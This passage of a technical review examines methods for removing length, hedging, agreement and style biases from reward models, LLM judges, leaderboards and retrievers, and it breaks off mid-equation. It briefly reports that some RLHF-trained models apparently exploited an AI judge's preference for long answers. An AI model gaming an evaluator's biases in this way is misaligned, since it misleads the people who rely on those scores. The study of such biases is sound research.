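Training can also lower the penalty by changing the arbitrary offset b(x), which does not affect the preference loss. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of answers to requests for explanations and to trivia questions, and that 80% of the explanations but only 20% of the trivia answers are long. A reward model adds 0.6 points to every long answer. If training lowers all its scores on explanations by 1 point, the length bonus and this shift together average −0.2 for both long and short answers. A long answer still earns 0.6 points more for its length than a short answer to the same prompt. The two distributions still differ in shape, so MMD would not be zero, but much of the penalty could disappear without changing how the model ranks answers to the same prompt. Comparing rewards only within a prompt would prevent this.

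The method is therefore causal in that it relies on an assumed graph. It does not test whether editing an answer changes its score, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that independence is necessary for counterfactual invariance but does not guarantee it. As they increased λ, the reward model ranked shorter answers higher, which they describe as a reduction in bias. That is correct until rank and length are unrelated, after which a higher λ produces a bias towards short answers.

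#### Splitting the representation

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes CausalRM, which doesn't require developers to name the spurious feature. It splits the model's internal representation of an answer into a "causal" part of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part of 512, and calculates the reward from the causal part alone. A second network tries to predict preferences from the non-causal part, and training changes the representation to make that network fail. In a test where a stock opening phrase occurred mostly in chosen answers, CausalRM's accuracy on data like its training data was 70.6%, compared with 67.1% for the MMD penalty and 59.2% for an ordinary reward model. When the researchers replaced the correct final answer in a mathematical solution with a wrong one, CausalRM's reward fell in 86% of cases,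 compared with 65% for the ordinary model. These edits are interventions, but the researchers use them only for testing. The training objective keeps information about preferences out of the non-causal part, but it doesn't keep spurious features out of the causal part. If length predicts the labels, the preference loss still favours including length in the causal part. Yang and colleagues prove that their approach can recover the relevant part, but the proof assumes that the data come from several environments in which the spurious features vary, and that the representation doesn't vary with them. The training procedure uses no environment labels, so the test results are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

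### Training on edited answers

A developer who can edit answers can teach invariance more directly by adding training pairs whose answers differ in known ways and labeling them accordingly.

#### Teaching quality and indifference separately

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes one such method, Crome. Its causal graph divides the properties of an answer into causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting. Crome assumes that the true reward depends only on the question and the causal attributes. A language model can list the causal attributes, and Crome does not need a list of the spurious ones, which may be numerous and unknown.

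Crome adds two kinds of pairs to the original preference data. For the first, a language model rewrites an answer to make one causal attribute better or worse. The better version is the chosen answer, so these pairs train the reward model to respond to quality. For the second, Crome attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question and labels them a tie, which sets the target probability at 50%. These pairs are meant to train the reward model to ignore any remaining differences between the answers, on the reasoning that such differences should not matter when neither answer is relevant. Crome then discards added pairs that an ordinary reward model already judges correctly and confidently.

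If Crome only improved answers, the rewritten answer would always win, and the reward model could learn to recognise the rewriter's style. Crome also makes some answers worse, and those rewrites lose, so the style is a poor guide to the label as long as the filter leaves similar numbers of improvements and degradations.

Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. It also outperformed the baselines on reWordBench's transformed pairs.

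The tied pairs are the weaker part of the argument. They teach the reward model to ignore style when both answers are off topic, but a neural network can learn that rule and still reward style when the answers are relevant. Also, some differences in quality don't depend on the question. An answer that contains instructions for making a weapon is worse than a harmless one, even if the user asked about gardening, so labeling the pair a tie is wrong. The improvement on safety suggests that these wrong labels did little damage there.

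Crome is more accurately called "causal" than a statistical penalty is, because it intervenes on texts. But it changes only the attributes that a language model identifies as real merits, so the claim that it makes the reward model ignore everything else depends on the assumed causal graph.

#### Matching length and matching content

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, edit the spurious feature itself. They treat an answer as a combination of content and length and make three assumptions:

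- content and length affect the reward only through the text of the answer
- a language model can change either one while preserving the other
- if two answers have about the same length, any preference between them reflects content.

The team sampled 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer. GPT-4o-mini wrote about 945,000 rewrites of two kinds. Some change the length but keep the content, for example by adding filler or cutting repetition. The others replace facts, remove detail or otherwise change the content without changing the length.

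The researchers use the content-preserving rewrites to diagnose length bias. Suppose a reference reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. If it prefers B after they shorten A to B's length, its preference has flipped. They count a pair as biased when more than half of its rewrites cause a flip, and by this definition 47% of the pairs were biased.

Each biased pair then supplies new training data. If A′ is the shortened version of A, the reward model learns to prefer B to A′. It also learns to prefer A to A″, a version of A with the same length but worse content. The final set contains 412,286 pairs.

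The label on the first kind of pair is questionable because it comes from the reference model's own verdict on the shortened answer, and the exercise is meant to correct such verdicts. The verdict can also flip because shortening removed something useful. The team used an automatic classifier to check for lost content, but it rejected fewer than 1% of these rewrites, so either GPT-4o-mini was extremely reliable or the check was lenient. The original labels don't guard against these errors, because the researchers set them aside. They had selected pairs in which the longer answer was preferred, so whenever the reference model also favoured the longer answer, the new label marks the originally rejected answer as the better one.

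Retraining the reward model on the new pairs reduced its bias, but there is little evidence that it improved the model's judgment. The table compares the original model with the retrained one. Guessing would give 50% in every row.

| Test | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs where people preferred the much shorter answer | 24.9% | 49.3% |
| RewardBench, chat | 71.8% | 49.1% |
| RewardBench, safety | 33.4% | 52.9% |
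| RewardBench, average | 48.6% | 50.6% |

The original model usually scored the longer answer higher, even when people preferred the shorter one. The retrained model no longer does so, but its accuracy fell 23 points on chat and is now close to chance in every category. Kim and colleagues describe its performance as more balanced across categories, though random scores would be equally balanced.

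In fine-tuning, a policy trained with the retrained model won 32.6% of comparisons against a reference model, compared with 28.5% for a policy trained with the original, and its answers were 45% shorter. Shorter answers alone don't explain the higher win rate, because a policy trained with ODIN, an earlier method that calculates separate scores for length and quality, wrote even shorter answers and won only 11.3%. The retrained model therefore seems to provide useful information about the policy's own answers, even though it barely beats guessing on RewardBench.

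The outcome also depends on how much of the model developers retrain. When the team trained only a small set of added parameters on the same data, accuracy on the pairs with a shorter preferred answer was 24.8%, essentially the same as before.

### Editing a trained model

Retraining is expensive, and not every developer has the data. Fein and colleagues instead remove a feature from the numbers that a finished reward model computes. Just before its last layer, the model represents a prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, h, which is a point in a space with many dimensions. If answers with and without a feature tend to lie in different places, the line from one group's average to the other's gives a direction for that feature:

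p = (average h with the feature − average h without it), scaled to length 1.

For verbosity, the two groups are verbose and concise correct solutions to the same maths problems. For hedging, they are identical answers with and without the hedging phrase from the earlier test. The edit then subtracts the part of h that lies along this direction:

h_new = h − α(p · h)p.

With α = 1, the edited representation has no component along p. To remove several features, the researchers first make the feature directions perpendicular to each other, so that they don't subtract the same component twice.

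The last layer is usually linear, so the reward is w · h plus a constant. The edited reward is then

w · h_new = w · h − α(p · h)(w · p).

The edit therefore changes the reward only if the last layer gives some weight to the feature's direction. It is equivalent to replacing the weights w with w − α(w · p)p, which a developer can do once, with no extra computation per answer.

Suppose h has two dimensions, verbosity lies along the first, and w = (0.5, 1).

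| Answer | h | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | (2, 3) | 4 | 3 |
| Padded | (6, 3) | 6 | 3 |
| More complete | (4, 4) | 6 | 4 |

The edit removes the reward for padding, and the more complete answer now scores higher than the padded one. But the more complete answer's advantage over the concise one falls from 2 points to 1, because the additional facts also made it longer.

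#### What the length edit changed

The table shows how the length edit affected the five reward models from the earlier tests. The middle columns give the change in how often each model scored a correct maths solution above an incorrect one. The last column gives the correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2, a benchmark which the researchers did not use to find the direction.

| Reward model | Change, concise correct solution | Change, verbose correct solution | Correlation with length |
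|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | −3.7 points | −37.1 points | 0.611 → 0.067 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-0.6B | −0.4 | +8.4 | 0.465 → 0.496 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-8B | −0.4 | +10.4 | 0.296 → 0.305 |
| Allen AI, Llama 3.1 8B | +0.7 | +19.3 | 0.369 → 0.441 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | +0.1 | +2.1 | 0.267 → 0.305 |

For the older DeBERTa model, the edit removed most of the correlation with length. Its accuracy on both kinds of solution was then about 46%, slightly worse than guessing. The model had been accurate on verbose solutions because it gave longer solutions higher scores. It could not recognise correct answers, and the edit could not change that.

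The newer models had penalised verbose solutions, and the edit reduced this penalty without harming their accuracy on concise ones. But on RewardBench 2 it increased the correlation between their scores and length, which was already positive. Fein and colleagues expected this, since cancelling a penalty on length makes long answers score higher. However, the models may not penalise length outside school mathematics, and there the same edit could create a bias towards long answers. The raw correlation is not enough to tell whether it did, because some long answers in the benchmark may deserve their scores.

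Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers' statistical test rules out a loss of 5 points or more, but that margin is lenient, because about 5 points separate the five best models on the leaderboard. The largest individual losses were 2.2 points for DeBERTa, which was already close to chance, and 1.9 points for the Allen AI model.

#### Hedging and confidence

The hedging edit gives the best evidence that removing a direction can reveal useful information. Before the edit, the Skywork model based on Qwen3-8B almost always scored a direct answer higher than a hedged one on MMLU, whether or not it could identify the correct option. After the edit, it scored the direct answer higher on 69.6% of the questions where it could identify the correct option and 49.7% of those where it couldn't. A general penalty on hedging had masked this difference.

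The test with "low", "medium" and "high" confidence labels gave mixed results. For the same Skywork model, removing the confidence directions at full strength (α = 1) raised the correlation between the confidence it preferred and its ability to answer from 0.18 to 0.39. For the Llama-based Skywork model, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. Removing them at half strength left that correlation at 0.35 and raised the Allen AI model's from 0.27 to 0.33. In the two Llama-based models, the directions evidently carried useful information as well as bias, and full removal discarded both.

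This method intervenes on the reward model's internal activity. Subtracting the length direction shows that it affects the reward, but not that it represents only length. It could also represent the style of the model that wrote the verbose solutions. The hedging direction is less ambiguous because the two versions differ only in a fixed phrase.

#### Why the edit fails for agreement

Fein and colleagues tried the same edit on agreement with the user. They found a direction by comparing answers that repeat the user's suggestion with answers that don't, then removed it. The table gives the results for the Allen AI model. The middle column covers questions the model could answer correctly before the user suggested a wrong answer. The last column covers questions the model had got wrong and the user got right.

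| Questions | Sides with a wrong user | Accepts a right user's correction |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 75.6% → 88.7% | 96.3% → 27.6% |
| MMLU | 50.0% → 36.2% | 82.6% → 37.2% |
| PlausibleQA | 26.5% → 23.2% | 70.1% → 27.5% |
| BigBench | 55.4% → 52.4% | 78.0% → 19.6% |

The edit reduced agreement with wrong users on three of the four sets, mostly by small amounts, and increased it on the fourth, the maths problems. It also removed most of the model's ability to benefit from a correct suggestion.

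A solution can be verbose whether or not it is correct, so verbosity can have its own direction. To score agreement correctly, however, the reward model must determine whether the user's claim is true. When it can't answer the question, the user's suggestion may be its best evidence, and it has no way to distinguish reliable suggestions from unreliable ones. Removing the agreement direction removes that evidence whether or not the suggestion is reliable.

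A further test supports this explanation. The researchers trained linear classifiers on the internal representations and scored them by the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Verbose and concise solutions were easy to separate, with AUCs from 0.84 to 1.00. Removing one direction lowered these to between 0.51 and 0.77. Agreement with a wrong user was hard to separate from agreement with a right one from the start, with AUCs from 0.49 to 0.77. No single direction contains only the unwanted kind of agreement, so the edit has no suitable direction to remove.

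#### Editing neurons and the last layer

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edit individual neurons throughout the network. Their method, CIRM, finds the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with any of five features (length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text) and fixes each at its median value. In causal terms, comparing two answers then gives a controlled direct effect, r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*), the difference in reward when both answers have the same neuron activity m*. Setting the neurons is an intervention, but the method chooses them by correlation, so they may also carry information about quality. On RewardBench pairs where the shorter answer was preferred, CIRM raised the accuracy of the reward model FsfairX from 77.9% to 78.0%, while a simple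 length penalty raised it to 85.1%. On pairs where the longer answer was preferred, the penalty lowered accuracy by 1.7 points and CIRM did not lower it. Shinoda and colleagues present this as avoiding the usual trade-off, but they edited about 1,900 of FsfairX's 2.2 million neurons, and an edit that changes few of the model's choices will have little effect on accuracy for either kind of pair.

*BiasReducer* edits only the weights of a reward model's last layer. It chooses which features to correct for each new dataset without using that dataset's preference labels. This method raised the average accuracy of five reward models by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on three tests of superficial bias.

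### When the feature carries information

The main objection to all these methods is that a superficial feature may be partly informative. Longer answers often contain more facts, and a hedge can be a useful warning. A reward model that ignores such a feature completely may be worse than one that overvalues it.

Let s be a feature's effect on the reward model's score and q its effect on quality, both on the Bradley-Terry scale, with q between 0 and s. The model overvalues the feature by s − q. If it is made to ignore the feature completely, it undervalues the feature by q, so the correction reduces the error only if q is less than half of s. For example, if a feature adds 0.8 points to the score and is worth 0.5, the model overvalues it by 0.3 before the correction and undervalues it by 0.5 afterward. The ideal correction would subtract 0.3 from the feature's effect on the score.

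Shinoda and colleagues found that locally weighted regression, one of the methods they compared with their own, clearly overcorrected the reward model FsfairX. The method estimates the reward that length alone would predict for each answer, then subtracts it. This raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, from 49.8% to 80.1%, but lowered accuracy on the easy comparisons from 88.4% to 59.6%. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%. The corrected model does better when the correct answer is the plainer one, so the method replaced a bias towards elaborate answers with a bias against them.

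Counterfactual invariance partially answers the objection. It requires the score to stay the same when length changes and everything else is fixed. An answer that is longer because it contains another fact also differs in content, so an invariant reward model may still score it higher. In principle, training on Kim and colleagues' pairs with matched content can teach the model this distinction. Information is lost through the substitutes developers use when they can't hold everything else fixed. An independence penalty also penalises the reward for facts that tend to come with length, a direction in the representation can mix length with completeness, and a rewriter can delete a fact while removing padding.

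The reply does not apply to features that matter even when the content is the same. Readers may want an explanation spelled out slowly, or may value brevity because it saves time. In those cases, length itself affects quality, so a reward model should not ignore it completely. Complete invariance suits features with no plausible value, such as triple spaces between words or the position of the correct option in a list.

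When a feature is partly informative, developers can adjust the penalty weight λ or the projection strength α to correct for it without removing it entirely, as the experiment with confidence labels shows. To choose the strength of the correction, they need an independent estimate of how much the feature should affect the reward, for example from the human choices between rewrites that Bharadwaj and colleagues collected. A lower correlation with length does not provide this estimate. The right strength will also vary by task, since one chosen on maths solutions may be too high or too low for medical advice.

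## Ranking answers, AI models and documents

Best-of-n selection compares answers to a single prompt, so only differences in score within that prompt affect the result. Researchers often measure length bias by pooling answers to many prompts and calculating one correlation between reward and length. This pooled correlation also reflects differences between prompts, such as the arbitrary offsets b(x). The within-prompt correlation, calculated separately for each prompt and then averaged, leaves these differences out.

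A correction based on the pooled correlation can create a new bias. Suppose a reward model ignores length but scores all explanations 2 points higher than all trivia answers.

| Answer | Words | Reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, shorter | 100 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Trivia, longer | 200 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Explanation, shorter | 300 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Explanation, longer | 400 | 3 | −0.2 |

The pooled correlation between word count and reward is 0.89. The best-fitting straight line rises by 0.008 points per word. Subtracting 0.008 points per word from each reward gives the last column and reduces the pooled correlation to zero. But the two answers to each prompt had equal rewards before the subtraction, and best-of-n selection now picks the shorter one for both prompts.

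### Correcting for length across prompts

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, proposed a more flexible version of this correction. They assume that a reward is the sum of a calibrated reward and a bonus g that depends only on the answer's length ℓ. To estimate g, they fit a curve to the rewards and lengths of a large set of answers, using locally weighted regression, which gives most weight to answers of similar length. The corrected difference between two answers is

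r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − [g(ℓ₁) − g(ℓ₂)].

The method needs no training, and correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor. It raised the RewardBench scores of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points.

The correction makes the strong assumption that two answers to a prompt, whatever their lengths, have equal true rewards on average, so longer answers can't be better in general. This conflicts with Hu and colleagues' study, in which human judges much preferred detailed answers to concise ones. The assumption also concerns pairs of answers to one prompt, while the curve averages rewards over all prompts. The curve therefore includes any tendency for prompts with long answers to have high or low scores, as in the table above.

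#### The re-test

Lamparth et al. and Fein et al. tested this calibration under best-of-n selection. A small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each of five reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The researchers fitted the calibration on 293 AlpacaEval prompts and tested it on 512 others. They compared it with Fein et al.'s activation projection, which removes the direction associated with length from a reward model's internal representation.

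The calibration succeeded by the pooled measure, reducing the mean absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. The within-prompt correlations were very different.

| Reward model | No correction | Calibration | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 |
| Allen AI, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 |
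| Skywork V2, Qwen3-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

After calibration, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers to the same prompt. The Allen AI model had already done so, while the other three had favoured longer ones. On school maths problems from GSM8K, calibration had the opposite effect. All five models ended with positive correlations between length and reward, and the mean absolute correlation rose from 0.076 to 0.096. The projection reduced it to 0.007. The reversal may be because harder maths problems have longer solutions and lower rewards. The fitted curve would then slope downwards, and subtracting it would add reward for length.

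The researchers used the calibration at its standard strength, which Huang and colleagues allow users to adjust. A weaker setting would have brought the AlpacaEval correlations of the three models that changed sign closer to zero. It could not have done so for the Allen AI model, whose correlation was negative before calibration and became more negative afterward.

The projection probably works better within prompts because of how Fein and colleagues found the direction. For AlpacaEval, they compared the two longest and two shortest of the 64 answers to each prompt, so differences between prompts cancelled out.

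#### Whether the selected answers improved

A correlation closer to zero doesn't guarantee better selections. The next table gives the percentage of maths problems where the selected answer was correct, followed by results on AlpacaEval. On AlpacaEval, a judge compared answers selected by the corrected reward model with those selected by the original, so 50% means no change.

| Reward model | Maths, no correction | Maths, calibration | Maths, projection | AlpacaEval, calibration | AlpacaEval, projection |
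|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 32.8 | 32.3 | 36.4 | 50.4 | 54.4 |
| Allen AI, Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 67.9 | 71.3 | 48.7 | 46.2 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.3 | 68.3 | 68.5 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-8B | 71.9 | 71.3 | 71.9 | 48.2 | 51.7 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 65.8 | 66.2 | 65.7 | 51.2 | 51.8 |

The calibration lowered the Allen AI model's maths accuracy by 3.6 points, or about 29 of the 807 test problems. The projection raised mean accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of that gain came from the old DeBERTa model. The other four models changed by at most 0.2 points, which is unsurprising because their rewards already barely correlated with length on these problems.

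On AlpacaEval, the projection helped four models by 1.5 to 4.4 points. It made the Allen AI model's selections worse, although it brought that model's correlation with length almost to zero. Lamparth and colleagues warn that small losses are hard to interpret because the win rate responds to changes in length even after adjustment for length. The maths results don't have this problem because the answers are either right or wrong.

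Accuracy on a standard test is a better guide than the pooled correlation, but an incomplete one. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which the RewardBench accuracy of ten reward models had a rank correlation of 0.75 with their results in best-of-n selection.

### Ranking AI models with a machine judge

The adjustment in that win rate comes from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). AlpacaEval ranks language models by how often GPT-4 Turbo, as judge, prefers their answers to those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. When Dubois and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo with its own ordinary answers, it won 22.9% of comparisons if told to be concise and 64.3% if asked for as much detail as possible.

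Their adjustment estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

P(model m preferred to baseline b) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ_m · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x).

The θ terms represent the general ability of the two models. Δ is the difference in length and s is its standard deviation. The tanh function levels off, so each additional word matters less as the difference grows. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the prompt. The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted probability with the length term set to zero. For example, if the ability terms add up to −0.4 and the length term is 0.6, the model wins 55% of comparisons on a prompt of average difficulty, but would win 40% at equal length.

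In causal terms, length is a mediator, because the choice of model affects the length and the length affects the judge. Removing that path leaves an estimate of the model's direct effect. This estimate has the usual weaknesses of regression adjustment. If a model's answers are longer when they contain more information, setting the length term to zero also removes some of the value of that information. And if a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, there are no examples at equal length.

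#### How the ranking changed

The adjustment narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. The range for Mixtral, an open model, shrank from 13.7–24.6% to 23.0–23.7%. Claude 2.1's range narrowed less, from 9.2–24.4% to 18.2–30.3%. Some of the remaining variation may reflect real differences in answer quality, because an instruction to be concise can also make a model leave out useful information.

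Models that write short answers gained the most. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Claude 3 Opus rose five places. The largest losses were among open models trained with RLHF, and Dubois and colleagues suggest that these models had exploited the judge's preference for length.

They checked the new ranking against Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The rank correlation over 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, a modest gain with a p-value of 0.07. The Arena ranking they used was not adjusted for length, so the result suggests that GPT-4 Turbo valued length more than human voters did, though the voters may also have favored longer answers.

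Huang and colleagues also used eight reward models to rank 184 language models by their AlpacaEval answers. After calibration, the rankings agreed better with GPT-4's judgments and with human votes. Because every language model answered the same prompts, the offsets b(x) cancel when comparing average rewards before calibration, but they can still distort the length curve that the calibration subtracts.

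### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Human votes can depend on style too. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), written by the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced an adjustment called style control. The ordinary ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, with one strength β for each language model. Style control adds a term for differences in style:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z).

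Here z lists the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages, and γ gives the weight of each. Each difference is divided by the two answers' total, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 20/1,020, or 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20/60, or 0.33. LMSYS then normalised the differences so that the weights could be compared.

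Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two models were equally strong, an advantage of one unit in normalised length would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 56%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight on lists rose to 0.111, because answers with more lists also tend to be longer.

The ranking changed noticeably, as these examples from August 2024 show. Tied models share a rank.

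| Language model | Ordinary rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The site, now called Arena, still publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. The right adjustment can differ between tasks. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), the search leaderboard switched to the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking by default in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes an extension that also controls for emojis and for how positive an answer sounds.

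#### When style is part of quality

The main objection to style control is that it may remove credit a model has earned. LMSYS points out that its analysis is observational, and that an unrecorded factor, such as step-by-step explanation on a reasoning question, may make an answer both better and longer. Arena concedes the same about positive tone. The regression gives each language model its own strength β, which allows for some models being both better and wordier in general, but not for a model writing longer answers when there is more to say.

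Readers may also value style for its own sake, and whether that should count depends on what the ranking is meant to measure, as it does for reward models. Publishing both rankings lets readers choose, but the gap between them measures how much of a model's score is associated with style, not how much is undeserved. LMSYS proposed randomised trials of length and formatting, which would at least separate the effect of style from that of the content that accompanies it.

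### Learning from clicks on documents

Search engines face a different problem when they learn from clicks. Users look mostly at the top results, so a relevant document far down the page gets few clicks because few people see it. This is called position bias. A simple model of it is

P(click) = P(user sees that rank) × P(click if seen).

*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) corrects for this with inverse propensity weighting. Each click is weighted by 1 divided by its propensity, the probability that the user sees the result.

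Suppose one document gets 30 clicks per 100 searches at a rank that every user sees. Another gets 10 clicks per 100 at a rank that only a fifth of users see. The raw counts favour the first document by three to one. Weighting gives

- 0.30 / 1 = 0.30 for the first document
- 0.10 / 0.2 = 0.50 for the second.

People who see the second document are therefore more likely to click on it than people who see the first. The correction makes the estimate less precise, because each click on the second document now counts as five. With only 100 searches for each document, the difference of 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.16, so the search engine would need more data before reversing the order.

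The method requires that users have some chance of seeing every relevant document, and that the propensities are known. A search engine can estimate them by swapping results between ranks for randomly chosen users. If the same documents get five times as many clicks at the top as at rank eight, users are five times as likely to see the top result as the one at rank eight.

Chatbot Arena can use a similar correction because its operators decide which models to show. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that new and leading models may appear more often than others, so the regression reweights the votes to keep this from biasing the scores. Since July 2025, Chatbot Arena has weighted each comparison in inverse proportion to how often it appears. LMArena notes that this widens the confidence intervals, as it does for clicks.

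Inverse propensity weighting is harder to apply to the preference data used to train reward models. The labeller normally gets both answers, so neither is hidden the way a low-ranked document is. But the dataset usually doesn't record how likely each pair was to be selected for labelling, or whether the labeller read a long answer to the end. Without this information, nobody can calculate the weights. Developers could record the selection probabilities when they collect new data. Weighting would then correct for pairs that are too common or too rare, but it would not separate the effect of length from the effect of completeness in answers where the two always occur together.

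### Why neural retrievers favour machine-written text

Causal analysis of the documents themselves is closer to the study of reward models. A neural retriever converts a query and a document into lists of numbers and scores relevance by how well the lists match. Several studies have found that retrievers built on language models rank machine-written text above human text with the same meaning, a tendency known as source bias.

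Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, attribute retrievers' preference for machine-written text to its usually low perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. To test this, they had Llama 2 rewrite documents at different temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Lower temperatures produced more predictable text, which the retriever ANCE scored higher. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8 on all three datasets.

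#### Machine rewriting as an instrument

The rewrites might still differ slightly in meaning, so the team also used an instrumental variable. This is a factor that changes the suspected cause but has no other connection to the outcome. Their instrument was the source of the document, human or machine. With only two sources, their two-stage regression amounts to

effect of perplexity = (mean score of rewrites − mean score of originals) / (mean perplexity of rewrites − mean perplexity of originals).

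If rewriting lowers perplexity by 10 and raises the score by 0.5, the estimated effect is −0.05 per unit of perplexity.

Wang and colleagues applied this to six retrievers on three datasets. The estimate was negative in 16 of the 18 cases, and significantly so in ten. The effect was significant for five of the six retrievers on the general web-search dataset, but for only one on the dataset of scientific papers. Effect sizes can't be compared between retrievers because they score on different scales.

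The weak point is the requirement that rewriting affect the score only through perplexity. A language model that rewrites a document may also make it clearer, use more common terms or put the main point first, but the formula attributes the entire difference in score to perplexity. The results therefore confirm that these retrievers often prefer rewrites, but they don't establish why. The temperature experiment is better evidence about the cause because all its texts are machine-written, though a high temperature can also make a text less coherent.

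The paper offers a theoretical reason for the effect. Under simplifying assumptions, changing a document's representation so that its words are easier to predict also raises its relevance score. One assumption is that training a model for retrieval leaves its ability to predict words intact.

#### Correcting the scores

To remove the bias, Wang and colleagues subtract the estimated effect of perplexity from each score:

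corrected score = score − (effect of perplexity × perplexity).

They estimated the effect from just 128 examples in DL19, the web-search dataset, and applied this estimate to all three datasets. The table shows some of the results. Negative bias favours machine-written text and positive bias favours human text. Ranking quality is a standard measure of how relevant the top three results are, with a maximum of 100.

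| Retriever and dataset | Bias before | Bias after | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, web search | −23.7 | 5.9 | 75.9 | 77.7 |
| ANCE, web search | −21.0 | 35.0 | 69.4 | 67.7 |
| BERT, Covid-19 research | −39.6 | −18.4 | 53.7 | 45.9 |
| TAS-B, Covid-19 research | −73.4 | −37.4 | 64.0 | 62.8 |
| BERT, scientific papers | −2.9 | 29.2 | 10.8 | 10.4 |

Quality usually fell by less than 2 points. But on the scientific papers, the correction made all six retrievers favour human text, and four of them became more biased than before. Huang and colleagues' calibration failed in a similar way within prompts. In both cases, a correction estimated on one set of comparisons was too strong or in the wrong direction for another.

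#### Rival explanations

Two later papers dispute the role of perplexity. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) reports that source bias depends on the supervised fine-tuning that turns a language model into a retriever. It measured how often a retriever, given human and machine versions of a passage, scores the one it predicts more easily higher. The more predictable version did not consistently get the higher score, so perplexity did not explain the bias.

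*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) traces retrievers' bias towards machine-written text to their training examples. Passages labelled relevant differ from those labelled irrelevant in fluency and in how specific their vocabulary is, and machine-written text differs from human text in similar ways. A retriever that learns to treat these surface differences as signs of relevance will favour machine-written text. The paper proposes choosing irrelevant examples that match the relevant ones on these features, or removing the component that corresponds to them from the retriever's document representations.

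Both remedies could transfer to reward models, since they need only texts, labels and access to the model. The second is similar to activation projection. An instrumental variable needs no exposure data either, but a good instrument is hard to find. For instance, an instruction to write more words would be a poor instrument for length because the extra words may add facts. The temperature experiment is easier to adapt. Fein and colleagues found only a correlation between rewards and the probability of a text under particular language models. Scoring rewrites of the same answers generated at several temperatures would help show whether predictable wording itself raises the reward, if people judged the rewrites equally good.

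## What happens when a language model is fine-tuned on a biased reward

Unlike best-of-n selection, which can only choose among answers a language model already writes, fine-tuning changes the model itself. A feature that adds a little reward can therefore become much more common. The size of the change depends on the reward for the feature, the strength β of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and which other features usually accompany the rewarded one.

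### How a small sensitivity grows

Suppose that an answer's length and the confidence of its tone are normally distributed under the starting model, with a correlation of −0.5 because hedges and qualifications add words. Both are measured in standard deviations from their averages under that model. The reward adds 1 point per standard deviation of length and 0.4 per standard deviation of confidence, and β is 1.

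The optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to exp(reward/β). With normally distributed features and a linear reward, this leaves their spread unchanged and moves their averages by

shift in feature j = (1/β) · Σᵢ wᵢ · Cov(feature i, feature j),

where wᵢ is the weight of feature i in the reward. The averages therefore become

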